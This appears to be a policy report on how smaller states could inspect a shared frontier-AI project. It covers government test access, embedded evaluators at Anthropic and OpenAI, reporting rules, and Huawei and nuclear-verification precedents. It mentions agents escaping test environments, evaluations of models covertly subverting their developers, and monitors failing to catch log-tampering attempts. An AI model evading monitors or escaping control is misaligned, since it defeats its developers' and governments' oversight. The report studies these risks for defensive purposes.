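An outer-tier state would be more exposed than Britain was. In a joint project, the developing members would control both the model and the permission to share it, so the state couldn't win over a friendly company first. It would also have only one developer to ask, whereas ENISA could study OpenAI's models while it waited for Anthropic. But a treaty could make access an obligation between governments, which Britain never had. Narayan said of his own arrangement that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when you rely on someone else's technology.

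### What the law can compel

UK AISI tests models under voluntary agreements. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to compel developers to take part. Giving it that power would take legislation. The institute does not seem to want to be a regulator. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the day Narayan announced the renewed access, says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

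Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI models, run its own evaluations and ask for corrective measures. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) traces these powers to Articles 91, 92 and 93 of the AI Act. The powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

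It is doubtful whether the powers apply to a model before its release. Stan writes that they do, but Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Specialists therefore thought that the Act did not cover the summer's incidents, in which agents escaped from their test environments.

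A Commission official disagreed in part, saying in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Under EU guidelines, even a model used only inside a company counts as on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects the rights of people there.

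According to a summary by Inc. Russia, UK AISI wrote to the Prime Minister on 30 November that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Governments then learn late what the models can do. A right of access that begins only when a model is sold would not help an outer-tier state during those months.

The EU has so far mostly asked developers for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which of them took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned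 of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Developers can't report what they don't know, which is one reason to let outsiders investigate directly.

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 without a legal order. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The Commission's new powers, then less than six weeks old, may have encouraged the company to agree, but the Commission has not said so. Hungary has since proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which would go well beyond testing a finished model.

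Martino Lena argues that even complete access would leave companies largely deciding what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Nothing obliges them to disclose that they have made these choices. An AI Office that received every test result could therefore still be checking a company against the company's own standard. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

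Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. But a British law like the EU's would have had little power over Anthropic in September, because the company was not offering Mythos 5.1 outside the United States. If such a law had applied, Britain and the United States would have made opposite demands of the company, and it would probably have obeyed the United States.

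### What Britain did with its access

UK AISI's December results illustrate what a foreign government can do with a model. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The models had to take administrative control of the simulated company's research systems without hints. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models' safeguards were off, so UK AISI had more than an ordinary customer's access.

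The result has important limits, most of which UK AISI listed itself. Nobody was defending the network, and an important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A fault in the router also gave the models an easier start than the designers intended. But more money, better tools or a human guide might have made the models more effective, and the institute regards its findings as a lower bound on what they can do.

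Britain used the result mainly to protect itself. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice alongside it, telling organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix known flaws within hours. The NCSC also warned that openly available models would probably reach comparable skill during 2027. This warning is valuable because a government can't rely on the safeguards of a model that anyone can download and alter.

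The institute's knowledge also reached the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who cited its letter of 30 November when he called for an agreement on AI among the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, in The Straits Times, reports that he quoted the institute's view that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute said it was highly uncertain about this, but a government without such a body would have had to take the warning from the companies or from another state.

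ENISA has had less time. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that in November the agency kept the EU's cyber threat level at "substantial", in a rating that did not yet take account of AI. The rating covered the two years to July 2026, before ENISA had Mythos 5, so it doesn't show that the agency's tests failed, but it does suggest that access can take months to change official advice.

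### People, money and time

Computing was a small part of the cost of the Zero Energy test. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Twenty runs with the more expensive model would cost less than $9,000, which any government could pay. Time might be a bigger problem, because the median run with GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. Ten such runs, one after another, would take almost 18 days, and developers have often allowed one to three weeks. A visiting team would need permission to run many copies at once.

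Most of the work went into building the test. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time the institute ran the test, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). In April, the best model had still failed to complete the institute's 32-step attack in seven attempts out of ten. A state therefore needs a permanent team that keeps making harder tests, because it can't reuse the same set for years.

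UK AISI has such a team. In April it had 100 million pounds in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and it can pay above normal government rates. The November budget added 500 million pounds to an earlier 200 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) does not specify how much of this money will go to the institute.

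The AI Office had more than 125 staff in April, but many of them do other work. The unit with the new enforcement powers has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In the autumn of 2025 the Office had unfilled leadership posts, rigid pay scales and a hiring process so slow that candidates took other jobs. It has since appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing and can call on a panel of outside experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. That will help it ask better questions, but a panel that meets occasionally can't spend months running evaluations. ENISA is not large either, and it took on two frontier models within days of each other.

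Few outer-tier states could match even the AI Office's unit. If a treaty gave each of them the same right to test, the largest would probably use it and the others would probably be unable to.

### Whose tests should a state rely on?

A state could build its own team, share one with other states, or rely on a report from a state that has one.

A national team can ask the questions its own government cares about. Singapore's institute, for example, tested a Google model for content that would be harmful in Singapore. UK AISI could also work closely with the NCSC, which helped review the security design of Zero Energy and published its advice with the results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, many of them set up with British help. UK AISI's free testing software, Inspect, makes it cheaper to start one. But most of these bodies will be small, and the September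 dispute showed that a foreign government can cut off even a strong one.

States could pool their specialists in a shared evaluator. Twelve states contributing eight specialists each would have 96, close to the number of technical staff that UK AISI had in April. The nearest existing example is ENISA, which serves all 27 EU members. In April, none of the eight national agencies that spoke to Politico reported having tested Mythos. By September, ENISA was testing a Mythos model on behalf of them all.

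When a shared evaluator has to wait for access, all its members wait too. Every EU country that relied on ENISA lost the same five months. The project might also refuse to admit the evaluator because it distrusts one member, and secrets would be only as safe as the least secure member that received them. Members may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so the same finding could satisfy some and alarm others.

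Separate national teams can catch more flaws than one shared team if they miss different ones. Suppose a shared team would catch 60 percent of serious flaws, and three national teams would each catch 30 percent. If the national teams' failures are independent, the chance that at least one catches a given flaw is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66 percent. If they all miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 30 percent. A shared team is therefore the safer choice for states that would otherwise copy one another's tests. Sharing Inspect, a framework for running tests, needn't make states miss the same flaws, because each state can write its own tests.

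Relying on another state's report takes by far the fewest resources. Any government can read UK AISI's account of Zero Energy and act on the NCSC's advice. But the reader depends on which questions the tester chose and how candid it is about the results. Other governments know about the faulty router because UK AISI disclosed it, and they could hardly have discovered it themselves. The tester may also leave out anything that bears on its own national security. The White House's reported request would have put Britain in this position, at least for a while, because the US would have tested each model before Britain could see it.

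On 30 November, Burnham announced that he was opening up UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries to help ensure that frontier models are safe. This arrangement falls somewhere between a shared evaluator and a borrowed report. It could greatly help states with few specialists. But if Britain alone negotiates access and runs the tests, the other states will depend on Britain, which depends on the United States, and another American restriction would cut them all off at once. Washington might also be more reluctant to share a model with Britain if it expected the results to reach many other governments.

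In May 2024 several governments agreed to create an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Before the network's first meeting that November, Adan, Guest and Araujo wrote *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, which considered what members could safely share. They thought sharing software, lessons about running an institute, evaluation standards and definitions of incidents posed very little risk, but expected members to be more reluctant to share details of a model's design or techniques for drawing out its best performance.

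Adan and colleagues wanted members to share some test results, partly so that institutes without access to a model would still know about its risks. But companies might refuse to let an institute test a model if they knew the results would be passed on, and governments might withhold findings about cyberattacks or weapons, which are among those an outer-tier state would most want to see. A network that relied on goodwill would probably share its methods more readily than its results.

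They also proposed tiers of membership. Core members, which would have established institutes, would get full votes and access to everything the network shared. Associate members, whose work on AI safety was just beginning, would have no vote and see only selected material. This makes sense for security, but a state in the project's outer tier that has no institute could also end up in the outer tier of the network that was supposed to help it check the project.

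For most outer-tier states, the best arrangement is probably a shared evaluator whose access the project's treaty guarantees, plus a few specialists in each capital. In the example above, the twelve states could each keep two of their eight specialists at home, which would leave 72 for the shared team. Two people could not test a frontier model properly, but they could read the shared team's full results, question its methods, rerun a small sample of its tests, and tell their own government when a summary was more reassuring than the evidence justified.

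## Who decides what the scientists may see and report?

Even if a treaty guaranteed access, its drafters would still have to decide who chooses the scientists' questions, which records the scientists may open and what they may tell others afterwards. The best evidence on such terms comes from late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies and see training and internal use as well as finished models. These evaluators came from nonprofits and other companies, so the terms are only an indirect guide to what a joint project would accept from a state.

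### From pledges to contracts

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge and promised "employee-like access". At the end of the month, leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement with President Trump. Independent evaluation was one of its four measures, but the accord did not specify how to carry it out.

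The terms discussed in the negotiations that followed were less generous than the pledges. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators as they worked, and another would have barred them from working at a second developer at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that let evaluators publish confidential information only with the company's consent.

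Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These replies are compatible with much of what Reuters reported. If a report relies mostly on confidential facts, a company that decides which facts are confidential keeps considerable control over it, even without approving the text.

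The evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter, which more than 200 researchers signed. The conditions were independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company.

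### The terms compared

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe the terms at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that OpenAI and Apollo published.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | METR may assess risks, incidents and company practices | Four set claims about models working against their developers |
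| Access | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, records and monitoring systems |
| Talks with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, with set exceptions | Pre-approved staff; with others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
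| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

METR's terms at Anthropic are better in almost every respect. They make exceptions for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The architecture exception would matter most to someone studying a model's internals.

OpenAI's four agreements also differ in who sets the questions. OpenAI chose the subject of METR's first assessment, which is OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to date, but METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks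 a lot like contract work. OpenAI's earlier account of its outside testing describes open-ended work in which evaluators apply their own methods. That freedom is valuable, but evaluators who control only the method can't investigate a danger outside the question they were given.

A list of permitted records also doesn't guarantee that the records are complete. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. A team with a fixed two-day slot would have written its report from the partial set.

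The number of scientists limits how much they can notice. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its scheme to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Krell replies that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He would still rather have the six people than none.

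### Who pays the evaluators?

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. The evaluators argued in their open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess, and Accenture plainly has such business with Anthropic. In its favour, Accenture could probably supply far more people than a nonprofit, and it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least a billion dollars in AI safety over five years.

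METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it access and free use of their models. It can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few other evaluators could do the same. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs a viable business model.

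An unpaid evaluator still needs the company to invite it back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Anthropic's three-tier scheme builds in this dependence. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Starting cautiously with a new partner is reasonable, but SecureBio has to write its first review knowing that Anthropic will afterwards consider whether to give it more freedom.

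### Apollo's four months inside OpenAI

Apollo's pilot shows how the clauses work together. Six people will spend four months inside OpenAI, or about two person-years, asking whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. The agreement calls this subversion. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. OpenAI's training gave models no incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not bring it out.
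3. No model has attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because monitors that can't recognise subversion would produce a clean record whether or not it had happened. The second is vulnerable to evaluation awareness. For the first, OpenAI is providing training data and a record of its interventions during training, much as Apollo asked developers to do in July.

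Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability. Each will include the questions that Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion.

The rule on conversations is the most unusual. Apollo can't publish what a pre-approved engineer says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week while agents were working, which bears directly on the third claim. Apollo could perhaps establish this from the monitoring logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know roughly where evidence was missing, but not that the monitor had been off.

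The rule is defensible because casual remarks are often wrong and a published error would be hard to withdraw. However, it requires Apollo to show OpenAI what OpenAI employees have said. An unapproved engineer who approached Apollo privately would be in a worse position, because Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

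METR's earlier work suggests a milder way to handle such evidence. For its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and tried to mark each conclusion that rested on non-public evidence. Readers could then discount those conclusions.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many safety researchers doubted that OpenAI's new safety program would be enough. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the assessors' access is very narrow. She says only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what an outsider has missed.

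OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, and thinks they plausibly satisfy the White House Accord. He also points out that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's much stronger pledge. Judging by the published terms, he is right that the pledge remains unmet, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would not have ordinary employee access.

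The dispute had begun before the terms appeared. In October CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees. An OpenAI spokesperson said they were fired for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

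The two accounts may describe the same acts, since a company and its employee could disagree about whether something was mishandling or helping an evaluator. Outsiders can't tell from the public statements. Either way, other employees who are unsure which conversations are safe will probably have fewer of them, and the evaluators will learn less, whatever their contract allows.

### When the evaluators work for a government

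An outer-tier state would have some advantages over METR or Apollo. It would pay its own scientists, and a treaty could guarantee their access for years. It could also insist on choosing the scientists, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The host would presumably still vet each person.

But the state would have interests of its own. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, countries in good standing would be both shareholders and customers of the project, so the state employing the scientists would earn money when a model was released. Almost no outer-tier state could meet the open letter's condition on other significant business.

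A government scientist also reports to a minister, who may have recently persuaded parliament to give up the country's own large training runs and may not welcome news that the project is unsafe. The host would review findings first, to protect secrets, and the scientist's own government would then review them to protect its relations with the host or its own reputation. The contracts with METR and Apollo deal only with the first kind of review. A treaty could forbid the project to suppress a finding, but it could not easily stop a government from withholding its own scientists' work.

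Secrecy makes this much harder to correct. The host would probably show its most sensitive material only to cleared scientists. Suppose these scientists find that the project's monitoring is weak and tell the one minister cleared to hear it. The minister then assures parliament that the country's own experts have examined the model. This is true but badly misleading, and the scientists might commit a crime by explaining why. Members of parliament would have to vote on the cost of membership, or on whether to stay in, without knowing what the experts found.

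METR would have more freedom to speak in a similar position. If Anthropic redacted something important, METR could say publicly that it thought the redaction was unjustified, as long as it didn't reveal the content. A treaty could give government scientists the same right, and also let them object publicly to what their own ministers say about their work. It could also let a small parliamentary committee question the scientists in private, without the minister present. Committee members could not repeat the details, but they could say whether the minister's account was fair.

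The host could reasonably object that every cleared politician is another person who might leak, and that even careful organisations are attacked. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which restricts access even within the organisation. Yet METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, the theft of a key for using public models and a systematic attempt to probe its infrastructure, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A government holding a joint project's secrets would probably face more capable attackers.

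Some of the precautions would be especially hard on small states. If a team of eight shares its most sensitive findings with only two members, each has only the other to check their reasoning. A rule against working for a second developer would somewhat limit METR's flexibility, but if a joint project barred visiting scientists from their country's own AI work, a small state that sent a team could be left without most of its specialists.

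### Three ways to report

Suppose the scientists test whether the project would notice a model tampering with the records of its actions. They stage 40 attempts, and the monitoring system catches 26. They could publish a report, send a confidential one to every member of the project, or announce only their conclusion and its limits.

| Form of report | What it contains | What an outsider can check | What an outsider must take on trust |
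|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | The method, the result of 26 out of 40, and a note of what the host removed | Whether the method suits the question and the numbers support the conclusion | That the counts are right and the redactions fair |
| Confidential report to all members | Also the 14 attempts that succeeded, with transcripts | Very little, except whether the members' public accounts of it agree | Almost everything; the members' own scientists can check the evidence |
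| Bare verdict with stated limits | "The monitoring is inadequate", which model the scientists tested, when, and what they could not examine | Whether the test covered the right model and the right question | The evidence and the reasoning |

A reader of the public report could calculate that, with only 40 attempts, the true catch rate might be anywhere from about half to nearly four-fifths. The reader could also argue that the staged attempts were too crude, or try the method on an open model. But the scientists would have to leave out the most informative evidence, which is how the 14 successful attempts worked, because it would guide attackers and perhaps future models.

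An independent reader of the full text can partly make up for such cuts. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions by four stated criteria, including their scope. Scientists from one outer-tier state could do the same for another's report. Publishing successive versions also helps, because readers can see what changed. METR (2026) released both its original review of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated one, with an appendix on how they differed.

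A confidential report gives the strongest evidence to people who can use it. Other states' scientists could count the results again, repeat the 14 attempts and disagree with the conclusion. Sending every state the same text would also stop the project from giving an ally a frank account and a less trusted state a reassuring one. However, the host might insist on removing anything the least secure member should not see.

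The two forms can be combined. For the risk report on four companies, METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. A state's scientists could follow the same steps, with the members in place of the companies.

The bare verdict reveals so little that the host would have few good reasons to block it. It would also have prevented the minister's misleading statement in the example above. But scientists make mistakes, and nobody can challenge their reasoning if they publish only a verdict. METR's review of the February risk report accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its evidence. A bare verdict would have shown only the agreement and left out the objection to the evidence, which was more useful to readers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*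 (2026), the reviewers drew on five passages missing from the public report and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. An outsider who saw only the verdict could not tell that review from a careless one.

American law is moving towards published audit summaries, which give more than a verdict but less than a full report. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that, from 2028, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. Under that law, however, the audited company both hires the auditor and publishes the summary.

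Whatever form the report takes, outsiders need to know that an inspection happened and whether the scientists reached a conclusion. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 models are flawed, and the scientists catch 60 percent of the flaws and raise no false alarms. They would therefore write 12 unfavourable reports and 88 favourable ones. If the host blocked all 12, and a quarter of the favourable reports also stayed private for harmless reasons, outsiders would see no report on 34 models and could not tell which 12 of them the scientists had found to be flawed. A right to publish at least the verdict would remove this ambiguity, so it is the one right that a state should not trade away.

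A treaty could set a date for releasing confidential inspection reports, with exceptions for material such as weapon designs. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* describes a similar idea in an open letter by researchers from 34 countries, which calls for a register of serious safety incidents that should eventually become public. On the day they finish a report, the scientists could publish a cryptographic commitment to its full text, like the one a host makes to its weights. When the report was released, anyone could confirm that no government had altered it since then.

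None of these clauses would stop scientists from censoring themselves. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had adjusted the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing apart from the redactions. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls. A state whose trade depended on the project would have more to worry about. A treaty could reduce the pressure by fixing the dates of later visits in advance, so that scientists could not lose their next visit over an unwelcome report.

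## What do older arrangements for inspection without control show?

The contracts that let evaluators work inside AI companies are only months old, so nobody knows how well their terms will work over time. Governments have much longer experience of inspecting technology that someone else controls. None of it involves AI models, but four arrangements bear on what an outer-tier state could expect: a British centre that examined Chinese telecoms equipment, a British-Norwegian project on dismantling nuclear warheads, the network that monitors for nuclear tests, and the F-35 fighter programme.

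### Reading Huawei's source code

In November 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. The government wanted to manage the risk from Huawei equipment that British phone companies were using in critical networks. The centre's staff, about 40 people by 2019, examined Huawei's source code for flaws that an attacker could use.

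The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes an unusual split of control between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget. But all the staff needed the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, chaired the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Accountants from Ernst & Young checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering, and reported no major concerns in 2018, 2019 or 2020.

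The centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the phone companies and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases, when a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details until Britain had protected itself, as happened in 2019. The public got an annual report. The board, including its members from Huawei, unanimously agreed the reports of 2018 to 2020, although these were highly critical of the company. None of the three had a confidential annex. Few of the AI evaluators' contracts provide for this much openness.

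The board's *2016 Annual Report* concluded that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later the board said it could provide "only limited assurance" of this, and it was still using the phrase in 2020.

### Was it the same code?

The board's main reason in 2018 was that the centre couldn't show that the code it examined was the code in use. Telecoms equipment runs binaries, which are files of machine instructions that other programs produce from source code. To check that it had examined the right code, the centre tried to build each binary itself from the source code and test whether the result was equivalent to the version Huawei had released.

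This ran into two problems. First, Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only part of the code. When the company delivered everything again in 2017, the centre found more code in every package than before. Second, Huawei couldn't reliably produce the same binary twice. According to the board's *Annual Report 2019*, Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its outdated tools could give different output from the same input.

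By the middle of 2018 the centre had matched one product, but no British phone company could install the matched version, because it needed other software that their networks didn't have. More than eight years after the centre opened, the board still couldn't be confident that the code the centre's experts had read was the code running in Britain.

The board's *Annual Report 2020* recorded progress, with matches for eight builds. But each match took a special project rather than coming from Huawei's normal engineering process, and the NCSC doubted that the company could keep producing them. Huawei had also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four phone companies, so the centre had to examine each version separately.

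An outer-tier state would face the same question about a model, and attestation is meant to answer it. The Huawei case suggests that disorder can be as big an obstacle as deceit, because even an honest host can't prove to visitors which version it is running if it has lost track of its own versions. As the board pointed out, proving that the code is the right code also doesn't show whether it is any good.

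### Were the faults fixed?

The code was often bad. In 2018 the centre evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. A later version had only six copies but still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

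The examiners also found lines that gave unsafe functions the names of safe ones, so a search of the source code for the unsafe names would have missed them. The board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of correcting it. A joint project's engineers could do something similar if they knew exactly what the visitors would look for.

The NCSC believed that the defects, which many different attackers could exploit, came from poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state. Huawei (2019) claimed that the report confirmed that its equipment had no backdoors. That went well beyond the evidence, since the centre had not been able to confirm which code the equipment was running.

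Huawei's record on repairs was mixed. The 2019 report found no material progress on the problems raised the year before. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board had seen no detailed plan and called the sum a proposed budget for activities not yet specified. The board also asked for a plan to repair just one product, and the NCSC and the phone companies found the plan they received unacceptable.

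A year later Huawei had repaired most of the individual faults found in earlier code quality reviews. But its repair of some critical flaws in fixed-line network equipment introduced another major fault, and the NCSC required it to rewrite the code completely. Work to replace an outdated operating system in the networks began 18 months after the NCSC identified the problem, and by December 2019 only 17 percent of the affected circuit boards had been updated or replaced. The board's *Annual Report 2021* described sustained progress on individual faults, but no overall improvement in 2020 towards the quality the NCSC expected.

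The inspectors could get Huawei to repair particular faults, but had much less success changing how the company wrote software. Visitors to a joint project might likewise persuade it to block one dangerous prompt, but not to change the training that made the model vulnerable.

Even the "limited assurance" depended on the centre's long familiarity with the faults. The NCSC knew roughly what was wrong with the existing equipment, and in an extreme case could direct Huawei on how to repair it, as it did once in 2019. It had no such knowledge of new products. An outer-tier state that had studied one model for a year might likewise lack this knowledge of the next model.

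### What ended the arrangement's usefulness?

In July 2020 the British government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Its main stated reason was that new American sanctions would force Huawei to use chips whose security Britain couldn't easily assess. The oversight board had no input into the decision. The board's reports may have made the decision easier to defend, but ministers had read several years of them without imposing a complete ban.

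The sanctions also hampered the inspectors. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, and the blacklist covered the centre because it was legally part of Huawei's British company. Some of the centre's testing tools and equipment arrived late or became harder to buy. Huawei also began to replace American components, so the centre needed more people who could analyse hardware. Britain lost some control over its own inspections because of a dispute between the United States and China, much as American restrictions disrupted foreign governments' access to AI models in 2026.

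In 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board insisted that the NCSC alone must make this choice. It also reported that Huawei had been late to renew the letter authorising the centre to operate independently. Both problems arose ten years into an arrangement that the board still considered effective, so a treaty shouldn't leave such rights to periodic renewal.

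The British arrangement differs from a joint AGI project in two important ways. First, Britain was a customer, and the equipment was on British soil. The government could tell its phone companies to buy from someone else, although the 2018 report mentions one company that installed a product despite the problems the centre had found. An outer-tier state could stop using the project's models and still be exposed to what they did elsewhere. Second, source code is much easier to understand than a model's weights, because an expert can often see from a line of code that it is unsafe.

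### A red light and a green light

The problem of secrecy is most extreme with nuclear warheads. If a country agrees to dismantle some of them, others will want proof. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries with nuclear weapons to help others acquire them, so foreign inspectors can't just look inside a warhead. Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that inspectors might identify a fake with fairly high certainty, but may be unable to prove that a warhead is real without opening it.

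In 2007 British and Norwegian scientists began working together on how to verify that nuclear weapons have been dismantled. It was the first time a country with nuclear weapons and a country without them had collaborated on this. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes an instrument called an information barrier, which measures a secret property of an object, compares the measurement with a standard both sides have agreed on, and reveals only whether the object passed.

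Their version consisted of a radiation detector and a box of electronics. Radioactive materials give off gamma rays with characteristic energies, so the box could check whether a sealed container held the material that the host had declared. It showed a green light if there was enough of the material and a red light if there was not. It deleted the measurements immediately.

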